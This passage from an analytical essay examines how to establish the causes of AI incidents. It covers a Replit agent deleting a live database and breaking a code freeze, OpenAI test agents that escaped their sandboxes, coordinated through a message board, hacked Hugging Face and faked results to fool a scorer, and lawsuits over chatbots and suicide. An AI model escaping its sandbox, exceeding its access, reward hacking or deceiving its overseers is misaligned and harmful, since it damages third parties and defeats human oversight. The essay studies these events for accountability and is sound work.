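| Change the model, then separate the database | 5 | 45 |
| Average | 27.5 | 22.5 |

The averages add up to 50, as they should, and the method treats both causes alike. But the averages don't describe anything that happened, because nobody repaired the system in both orders, and no fact about the accident requires giving the two orders equal weight. Equal weighting is a convention that people can adopt because it seems fair.

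The result also depends on choices made before the calculation. If the best available replacement model wipes the data 25% of the time instead of 5%, the averaged split becomes 37.5 points for the database and 12.5 for the careless model. The model's share of the blame nearly halves because the replacement is worse. If we instead keep the replacement that wipes the data 5% of the time and count the user's request as a third cause, because an agent with no task does no damage, the database gets 17.5 points, the request 17.5 and the model 15. No further experiment could settle which split is correct, because they all rest on the same facts.

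Courts still divide responsibility, as the jury did in the Tesla case. An averaged split could inform such a judgement, but presenting it as a measurement of causation would be misleading. The four percentages in the first table are more useful for preventing future accidents, because they show the effect of each repair alone and of both together, and people can estimate them by experiment.

### Replit's repair and what it left alone

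Within days of the deletion, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback and add a mode for planning without changing any code. Replit now documents the separation as standard. The agent's sessions connect to a development database, and the published app uses a different one. This protects the live records from a mistaken command in the agent's ordinary work, whichever model issues it. Replit could remove this hazard without finding out why the agent had ignored its instructions.

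Separating the databases was clearly the right first step for a company in Replit's position. In the invented example, a more careful model prevents no further harm once the databases are separate. But that is true only of this one hazard, and other customers use the same model on systems with hazards that Replit can't remove. In another incident in ROGUE-AI's collection, Anthropic's Claude Code destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a site for people who work with data, by running a command against the wrong target. A developer that makes its model more careful reduces the risk in all these systems, including those where nobody has noticed the hazard yet.

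Separating the databases also did not address Lemkin's complaint about the freeze. On 20 July, two days after the deletion, he tried again to stop the agent from changing code and reported that it broke the freeze in their first exchange of the day. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, and said no vibe-coding service had solved that problem.

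## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: a full record and an unsettled cause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The researchers who reconstructed the Replit accident did not have the agent's logs, but this time an enormous quantity of logs survived, containing most of what the agents did, the messages they sent one another and the reasoning they wrote out. Outside researchers were reading them within three weeks. No other AI incident has come as close to a crash investigation, but the inquiry established what happened much better than why.

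### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no route to the internet. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products to see what the models could do without them.

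On 8 July, agents found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Some also reached the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. About 700 agents then joined an intrusion that gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and code. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

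OpenAI did not know for a week that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July, while following up a separate alert, OpenAI's security staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. This confirmed that the agents were responsible, because Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

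### Six days with the logs

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI invited them in for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, for six days in all.

The extra visits changed what the team found. It began with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI and had about 285 by the second visit. A check then suggested that these covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple text search for the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test the new set, the team drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents look for the action that wrote each one. The agents found it for 93 messages and identified a likely author for six more. The team concluded that it now had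 a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The investigators learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records only after they had the fuller set. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a group project, was the name of an agent. A successor with nearly the same name had handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

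Nobody could have read this material in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. The team therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. Its analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and contained mistakes. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

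The records also had problems. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain results that an agent had faked. Every fake the team found was a small and obvious test, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that the fakes were meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. But a good fake would be hard to spot. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent happened to read a clock. In a check against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. The Cobalt's crash recorder held far less data, but the car could not alter it.

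How the attack died down is also partly unexplained. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, but they don't know what it was.

The worst gap for a causal inquiry was that the investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This is easy to defend as a safety measure, but it prevented the investigators from putting the model back in the same situation with one thing changed.

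### What the inquiry left out

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six were about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the benchmark had contributed to the incident.

The agreement left out three topics that the investigators had earlier said an inquiry of this kind should cover: how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. Nor did it cover agents' use of message boards in training since May or their continued attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

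Some of these exclusions leave out possible but-for causes. According to OpenAI, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an earlier message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the shared service. They rebuilt it, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July. The July attack would not have happened if testing had stayed paused. Trout and colleagues wanted investigators to examine a deployer's decisions for reasons like this. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

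### Why the agents wanted to get in

The two reports give different accounts of the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend) and says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. But the agents already had a way to produce the flags. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full report, says they had developed a universal cheat within four hours.

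According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents lacked a way to make their cheating look like honest work. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would search their transcripts for signs of cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using any such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

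The evidence for this motive is decent but not conclusive. AI analysts labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They judged the main motive to be understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. The team had no time to check the labels carefully and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

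If this is right, the agents' false belief about the scorer is a likely but-for cause, and OpenAI does not mention it in its explanation. It would also be one of the easiest causes to test, because an experimenter could tell the agents truthfully how OpenAI scored them and run the tasks again. They might still cheat, but they would have much less reason to break into another company.

Judging by the transcripts, the agents' mistake also looks like an error of decision rather than of understanding, in the scheme that Ezell and colleagues proposed. In the Replit rebuild, agents often had the relevant fact but failed to see the danger. Here many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none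 did. The remark about peers, like the Replit agent's claim to have panicked, suggests a cause but doesn't prove it.

### How good is OpenAI's explanation?

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. It traces the models' underlying habits to training. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

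ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This fits the transcripts, in which agents often went looking for help after deciding that their task could not be done.

This is still only a correlation, with an obvious confounder. An agent that solves its task can stop, while one that cannot may keep going until its budget runs out, so unsolved tasks also gave agents more time to find the board. To separate the effect of an unsolvable task from the effect of extra time, OpenAI would need to give the same model solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task and compare what the agents did in each hour of work. It reports no such test. The materials may already exist,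 because the agents themselves built solvable versions of many of the target programs.

The count of "unsolved" tasks may also understate how many were broken. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. If that estimate holds for the tasks OpenAI ran, models must have solved some of them in unintended ways.

The evidence on running time is somewhat better. OpenAI gave its agents different budgets for reasoning, and participation in the message board rose with the budget. Because OpenAI set the budgets, this comes close to an experiment, provided that each budget covered a similar mix of tasks and models. OpenAI does not say whether it did. Even then, the result would not show that agents become more inclined to misbehave as they run, because an agent that runs for days also has more chances to find a message board. OpenAI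 believes that its agents did turn to more improper methods over time, but checking that would require comparing the rate of misconduct per hour early and late in a run.

The main evidence that agents influenced each other is the timing. On the morning of 11 July, an agent confirmed a way to extract files from Hugging Face, and others spread the news on the board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Such an abrupt jump is hard to explain without the posts. It is less clear whether the board made agents more willing to attack or only gave them the means. The investigators' main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, so they had no comparison group of agents that never saw it.

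Only a small share of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that it behaved better than the research model, or only that OpenAI launched fewer agents on it.

### What retraining would test

OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that cheating had earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received credit. Similar cheating became more common over the runs that contributed to the incident, as did probing of off-limits systems. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

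The mechanism is plausible because it may also have made GPT-4o flattering. But a model also becomes more capable during training, so it could succeed at more break-ins in the final weeks than in the first even if rewarded cheating had not made it more likely to attempt them.

Rewarded cheating is also only one possible cause within the training. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool, and it believes the model's habit of improvising channels came from that collaboration training. Some of the training also happened while an earlier message board and an unintended route to the internet were available, so the model may have learned that such things were worth looking for.

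To test the effect of the rewards, OpenAI would need a saved copy of the model from before the habit took hold. It would train that copy twice, once with the original rewards and once with no reward for cheating answers, and keep everything else the same. Both versions would attempt the same ExploitGym tasks, with the same budgets, in a secure environment. If the version not rewarded for cheating rarely attacked anything, the rewards would be a but-for cause. If it attacked as often as the other version, the collaboration training might be the cause, or there might be two causes, each sufficient on its own. Chance also affects training, so one pair of runs could give a misleading result.

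That would be expensive for a model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing copies saved at different points in the original training would be cheaper and would show when the tendency appeared, but not which part of the training produced it. OpenAI has not reported doing either. It plans to add safety data, penalise misconduct, widen its monitoring and tighten its sandboxes all at once. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent another attack, but if the next model behaves well, nobody will be able to tell which change was responsible.

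### The one experiment

The remaining part of OpenAI's account does rest on an experiment. After the incident, the company built a test to measure how often a model attacks out-of-bounds systems while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the plain prompts it uses for research with the system prompt and scaffold from its products. With the product setup, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline.

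That effect is so large that even a sloppy experiment would probably have detected it. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the scaffold together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Testing all four combinations would separate their effects. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model it tested. It may not have been the research model, because OpenAI had stopped running that one by 25 July. OpenAI also describes the product setup as ChatGPT's in one passage and as Codex's in another.

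As with Grok's instructions in 2025, the result also doesn't clear the weights.

A rate measured on single agents is also hard to apply to a crowd, because one agent can draw in others. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 agents would attack something under the research prompt. The 1% is invented, as OpenAI has not published its baseline. A hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attackers from 100 to one, but in July a single agent opened the main message board and more than a thousand others followed it there. A better test would let the agents find one another.

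### How well AI judges find causes in long logs

Wijk and colleagues had little choice but to rely on AI analysts. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* gives some idea of how reliable such analysts are. Researchers at Scale AI built its benchmark, MegaRCA-Mix, from 50 failed agent runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens. Human annotators labelled the first consequential error in each run, using a set of error categories. An AI judge gets the full record and tries to match their label.

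The researchers score the judges by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a judge's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the real faults that the judge finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

To get a high F1 score, a judge must raise few false alarms and miss few real flaws. In one exercise, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 looked for runs that had failed because of a flaw in the test itself. On its first reading, it raised no false alarms but found only 5% of the flaws, for an F1 of 0.10. After one more round of searching, it had found half of them, still with no false alarms, and its F1 rose to 0.67.

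The best reported score on the main task is 0.608, which Opus 4.8 reached after three further prompts to look for evidence it had not yet examined. It scored 0.471 on its first reading and 0.479 when only asked to reconsider, so most of the gain seems to have come from reading more of the log. Similar prompting could lower accuracy when a log was short enough for the judge to have already read it all. On one set of these logs, GPT-5.5 fell from 0.516 to 0.437.

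Scores also fell as the logs got longer, and in the longest third of MegaRCA-Mix the extra searching didn't improve them. This is discouraging for anyone investigating an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a single one could be many times longer than the benchmark's median. Consistent with this pattern, their early sweep for deception missed the falsified records, which were found only in follow-up work.

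Newer models may well do better, and the benchmark is imperfect. Its creators warn that people also struggle to label such long logs reliably, and that the categories may overlap. Even a perfect score would mean only that the judge agreed with the annotators about where a run first went wrong. Confirming that the error caused the failure would still require a rerun.

### What each level of access can establish

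Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by what they can examine. Some have access to the model and its training data, some only to the logs and settings around it, and some only to its outward behavior. This incident involved parties in all three categories, though none fits its category exactly.

| Investigator | Evidence within reach | What it could establish | What it could not establish |
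|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Records from its own systems | What the intruders did there and how to shut them out | Why the agents attacked |
| METR and Redwood Research | Transcripts with written reasoning, the message board, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | The order of events, how the agents coordinated, the reasons they wrote down | Whether a different task, prompt or training run would have prevented the attack |
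| OpenAI | All its logs, the weights and the training records | In principle, any of these causes, by rerunning or retraining the model | Whatever the logs had lost or the agents had successfully faked |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the findings in their hypothetical case as high confidence for the party with full access, medium for the party with logs and low for the outsider. That works as a rule of thumb about causes, but logs can prove events beyond serious doubt, and nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Full access also justifies high confidence only if someone uses it to run the experiments, and most of OpenAI's explanation still rests on correlation even though it had full access.

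Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a model's internal activity may be lost within moments unless someone has set up a recording beforehand, while the durable evidence usually stays with the developer. The victim often has the least access to evidence. In this case, much of the short-lived evidence survived because OpenAI routinely saves its agents' written reasoning. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, which should help investigators who depend on logs but won't give them a model to test.

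### Who should investigate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes in the United States and is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. It can take custody of wreckage and compel people to hand over records. Airlines and manufacturers help gather the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but they have no part in deciding the probable cause.

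Wijk and colleagues had none of these powers. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from their report. It let them quote only 30 snippets of the agents' raw reasoning, and it cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The team took no payment apart from the computing credit. The team kept the right to state whether the cuts mattered, and it says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the team's conclusions.

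METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that this pressure affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

Critics have argued that people cannot be independent of a company if they need its goodwill to be invited back, and that OpenAI got credit for openness without the scrutiny. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, describes such inquiries as limited and voluntary and says they left important questions unanswered. Forlini (2026) points out in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents.

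OpenAI calls the exercise an independent review and says it informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI justified many of the cuts as protecting intellectual property. When the investigators asked for broader data in early August, OpenAI replied that reconstructing it would take substantial extra time, but provided most of it about two weeks later. The investigators consider the inquiry an excellent precedent.

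The critics are right that the report was not independent in the NTSB's sense. Still, it does not read like a whitewash. The later visits made it more embarrassing for OpenAI, yet the company kept supplying data. The restriction on scope weakened the report most, because it left the explanation of how training produced the behaviour entirely to OpenAI.

In the following weeks, several people proposed more permanent ways to investigate AI incidents. METR has called for independent root-cause investigations, The Decoder reports. There would be many cases to investigate, since METR's own survey in May 2026 had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts called for a new federal agency to investigate such events. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman named the FAA and the NTSB as examples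 worth copying, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026).

OpenAI asked lawmakers for different measures. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release. The company also supports compulsory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Auditors might prevent some accidents by looking for whatever could go wrong, but explaining a particular accident after it happens is an investigator's job.

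The federal government concentrated on reporting. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

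Reporting rules did little to help explain the Hugging Face attack. According to GovAI, California officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

A standing body for AI would also need a place secure enough to run a model that has already broken out of one sandbox. The NTSB can keep a wreck in a hangar and examine it there, but the most useful way to examine a suspect model is to run it. To find out how the behaviour arose, investigators would also need the developer's training data and a great deal of computing power.

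## Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide: proving that a conversation caused a death

OpenAI's logs recorded in detail what its agents did to Hugging Face, but not why they did it. The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide also begin with an unusually full written record. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to the death of their son Adam, a Californian high school student who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. The parties agree that he was using ChatGPT, but disagree about whether it was defective and whether Adam would have lived if it had behaved differently.

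### What the Raines allege

The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They claim defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability, which doesn't require proof that OpenAI was careless, and negligence, which does. In the complaint, they call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). ChatGPT allegedly validated Adam's plans and presented itself as the only confidant who understood him. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, but the conversations continued. In an amended complaint that October, the family added that OpenAI had twice loosened the model's rules for such conversations in the year before he died.

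None of these is a manufacturing defect. The Raines do not argue that Adam got a bad copy of the model, since everyone using that version had the same weights. The update that made GPT-4o notoriously flattering cannot have contributed either, because Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before its release. When OpenAI withdrew that update, it probably restored the version he had been using before he died.

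The allegation about the flags resembles part of the case against Tesla, whose car detected a parked Tahoe and did not brake. In both cases, the plaintiffs can point to a danger the system registered and the lack of a response, without explaining what happened inside the network.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. According to OpenAI, the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that he had experienced suicidal thoughts and other serious risk factors for several years before he first used it.

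OpenAI also attributes the death, to the extent that it had any "cause", at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, in a passage that Futurism quotes. OpenAI's terms require parental permission for users under 18, and forbid bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards or using it for self-harm. OpenAI says he broke all of these rules, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists two further defences. One is comparative fault, which would reduce any damages by Adam's share of the blame. The other is Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

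The evidence of earlier risk helps both sides. OpenAI can use it to argue that Adam would more plausibly have died even without ChatGPT. But the evidence came from his own messages, so the Raines can use it to argue that the chatbot had ample warning. A person's vulnerability also does not rule out a product as a cause, since both can be but-for causes of the same death.

Misuse is a weaker defense. A company that offers a chatbot to the public can expect some distressed teenagers to use it without permission. In California, misuse completely excuses a manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it.

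### Where the cases stood in late 2026

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026; coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026), and *Raine* had not reached a verdict. Others are suing OpenAI outside this group. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private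 plaintiffs in one week of October.

Coordinating the cases makes sense because they share many questions, such as how OpenAI designed GPT-4o and what its staff knew. But the alleged injuries differ. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that some plaintiffs say ChatGPT endorsed suicidal thoughts, while others say it reinforced delusions. Even with shared evidence, each family will still have to prove what happened in its own case.

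### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. The article predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation.

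Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide the following February. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, which had licensed technology from the company. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an important ruling for families bringing such lawsuits. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide what caused the death.

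The court held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. It relied partly on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The judge in that case had treated Lyft's app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked. Courts had refused to treat the ideas in *Dungeons & Dragons* books or violent video games as products. Garcia made both kinds of complaint. She objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide, but also to the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and to the programming that gave characters human mannerisms such as stuttering.

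This distinction is easy to apply to the software around a model but hard to apply to the model itself. An age check is plainly a design feature. A model's tendency to flatter users, or to keep a distressed person talking, also results from the developer's choices, but it causes harm only through words, so a court could reasonably place it on either side of the distinction. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says courts ask whether particular features work like the components and safety mechanisms that product law already covers. That approach favours plaintiffs who can identify a missing safeguard over those who blame the model's general tendencies.

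A missing safeguard must still be a but-for cause of the death, meaning that the death would not have happened with the safeguard in place. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but this is doubtful for some of the defects. Until August 2024 the app was rated as suitable from age 12, so an age check would have kept Sewell out only if the company had also raised the minimum age.

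No jury considered any of this, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with several other families' suits. They did not publish the terms. The ruling therefore remains an early decision by one trial court, and California judges need not follow it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, raised the possibility that intermediate wins like this one would give plaintiffs false hope. But in March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California state courts held social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those verdicts don't settle how a jury would treat a chatbot, but they suggest that plaintiffs have some chance of proving causation in such cases.

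### What a complete transcript leaves out

To win their claim about the model's design, the Raines have to prove that the design produced the chatbot's replies and that those replies led to the death.

An investigator with access to the model can test the first link. They can rerun a conversation from a certain message under the earlier and later safety rules, and count how often the model continues the conversation, gives a helpline number or ends the conversation under each set. This would be a matched control like the one in the Replit rebuild.

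The second link can't be tested this way. The transcript preserves what Adam read and wrote, but nobody can give him a different reply and see what he does. Even a single changed reply would alter his next message, and after a few turns the real transcript would no longer show how the conversation would have gone. An investigator could have another model play his part, but that would show only how the other model predicts a troubled teenager would respond. The driver's choices raised the same difficulty in the Tesla case, but once the car was heading for the Tahoe at 62 mph without braking, physics determined what happened next.

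Counting words or messages can show what a conversation dwelt on, but not what the person would have thought about otherwise. The Raines' lawyers count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, and OpenAI's lawyers count more than 100 times it urged Adam to get help. Some messages could well appear in both totals, since a message with a crisis line often mentions suicide. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, a father in another of the San Francisco cases says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions.

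A detailed transcript can also lead an expert to overestimate the chatbot's role, because experts tend to choose among the causes they know about, and arguments at home, troubles at school and sleepless nights leave no comparable record. The opposite mistake is to overlook the chatbot. In *Garcia*, according to the complaint, Sewell's therapist did not know that he used Character.AI and blamed social media for his condition.

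Proof is still possible. Courts already decide whether a hospital's negligence led to a patient's suicide, using medical records and testimony from people who knew the patient. Psychiatrists call a systematic reconstruction of this kind a psychological autopsy. The most useful parts of a transcript would be those where the person was about to tell a parent about their suicidal thoughts and the chatbot argued against it, because they point to a specific chance of rescue. A jury has to find only that the person would more likely than not have survived otherwise.

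The claims about warnings raise a somewhat easier question, whether a parent would have acted differently if warned. Garcia alleged that if she had known the dangers, she would have kept her son off the app and sought other help. A parent can testify about that, and lawyers can compare the testimony with how the parent handled other risks. In Florida, a plaintiff who never read a product's existing warnings generally loses such a claim. Even if a parent would certainly have acted, they must also show that this would have saved the child.

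### The probability of causation

As with GM's switch, proving that a product can cause a kind of harm (general causation) doesn't prove that it harmed a particular person (specific causation). When no physical trace connects a product to an injury, as with many cancers blamed on chemicals, experts often use the statistics that proved general causation to estimate how likely it is that the product caused that person's injury.

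They start from the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not. Suppose 100 people in a large group of non-users develop some illness, and 130 do in an equally large group of users. The relative risk is 1.3. If the product explains the whole difference, it accounts for 30 of the users' 130 cases. A user with the illness, picked at random, then has a 23% chance of being one of the 30. In general:

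probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

A relative risk of 2 gives a 50% probability that the product caused a particular user's illness, and a relative risk of 3 gives 67%. Civil courts require a plaintiff to show that causation is more likely than not, so some American courts have looked for a relative risk above 2 when the evidence is mainly statistical. Under that rule, none of the 130 users in the example could win, although the product made 30 of them ill.

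The formula depends on assumptions that are hard to defend for chatbots, including that the two groups differ in nothing else that affects the risk of self-harm. Suppose people in serious distress have ten times the usual risk, and they make up 20% of heavy chatbot users but only 10% of everyone else. The heavy users' average risk is then 2.8 times that of a person who is not in distress, and everyone else's is 1.9 times. Dividing the two gives an apparent relative risk of 1.47 and a "probability of causation" of 32%, even if chatbots have no effect on self-harm.

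The formula also treats each person as average, which matters for OpenAI's argument about prior risk. If a chatbot doubles everyone's risk, the probability that it caused a given death is 50%, whether or not the person was already vulnerable. If it instead adds the same amount to everyone's risk, the probability is 50% for someone whose risk rises from 1 to 2, but only 9% for someone whose risk rises from 10 to 11. If chatbots do most harm to people who are already unwell, the probability for a vulnerable person could be higher than the average. A court therefore can't determine from prior risk alone whether to raise or lower the figure.

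Finally, the formula assumes that the exposure protects nobody. If chatbots cause ten deaths in a group and prevent ten others, the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, although ten people died because of a chatbot. Chatbots may well prevent some suicides. Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey in 2024 of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them said without being asked that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. Epidemiologists such as Sander Greenland add that the formula can miss cases that would have happened eventually but happened sooner because of the exposure. For both reasons, the true probability can be higher than the formula's answer.

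### What studies have found

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represented roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

These figures don't give a relative risk, because they include no comparison with similar people who don't use ChatGPT. They also count people who mention suicide, most of whom may be looking for help. A count of deaths among users wouldn't be enough to show that ChatGPT raises the risk, either. At the worldwide suicide rate of about nine per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of its 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Thirty-three lawsuits therefore can't show that the rate is higher among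 users, but they can't rule it out either, since most families never see the transcripts and few sue.

In a 2026 study, Jared Moore and colleagues analyzed 391,562 messages from conversations between chatbots and 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Because everyone in the study had reported harm, it can't show how often similar conversations end harmlessly.

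Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose notes described possible harm, most often worsening delusions. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians can record only what they learn about. But some of these patients might have got worse anyway, and the records contain no matched group to compare them with.

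A survey of 20,847 American adults, published by Roy Perlis and colleagues in 2026, compared people who used generative AI every day with those who didn't. The daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate symptoms of depression. Putting 1.3 into the formula to get the 23% above would misuse this result. The survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, so depression may have led to the AI use. It also didn't measure suicide, and for a condition as common as depression, the odds ratio exaggerates the relative risk.

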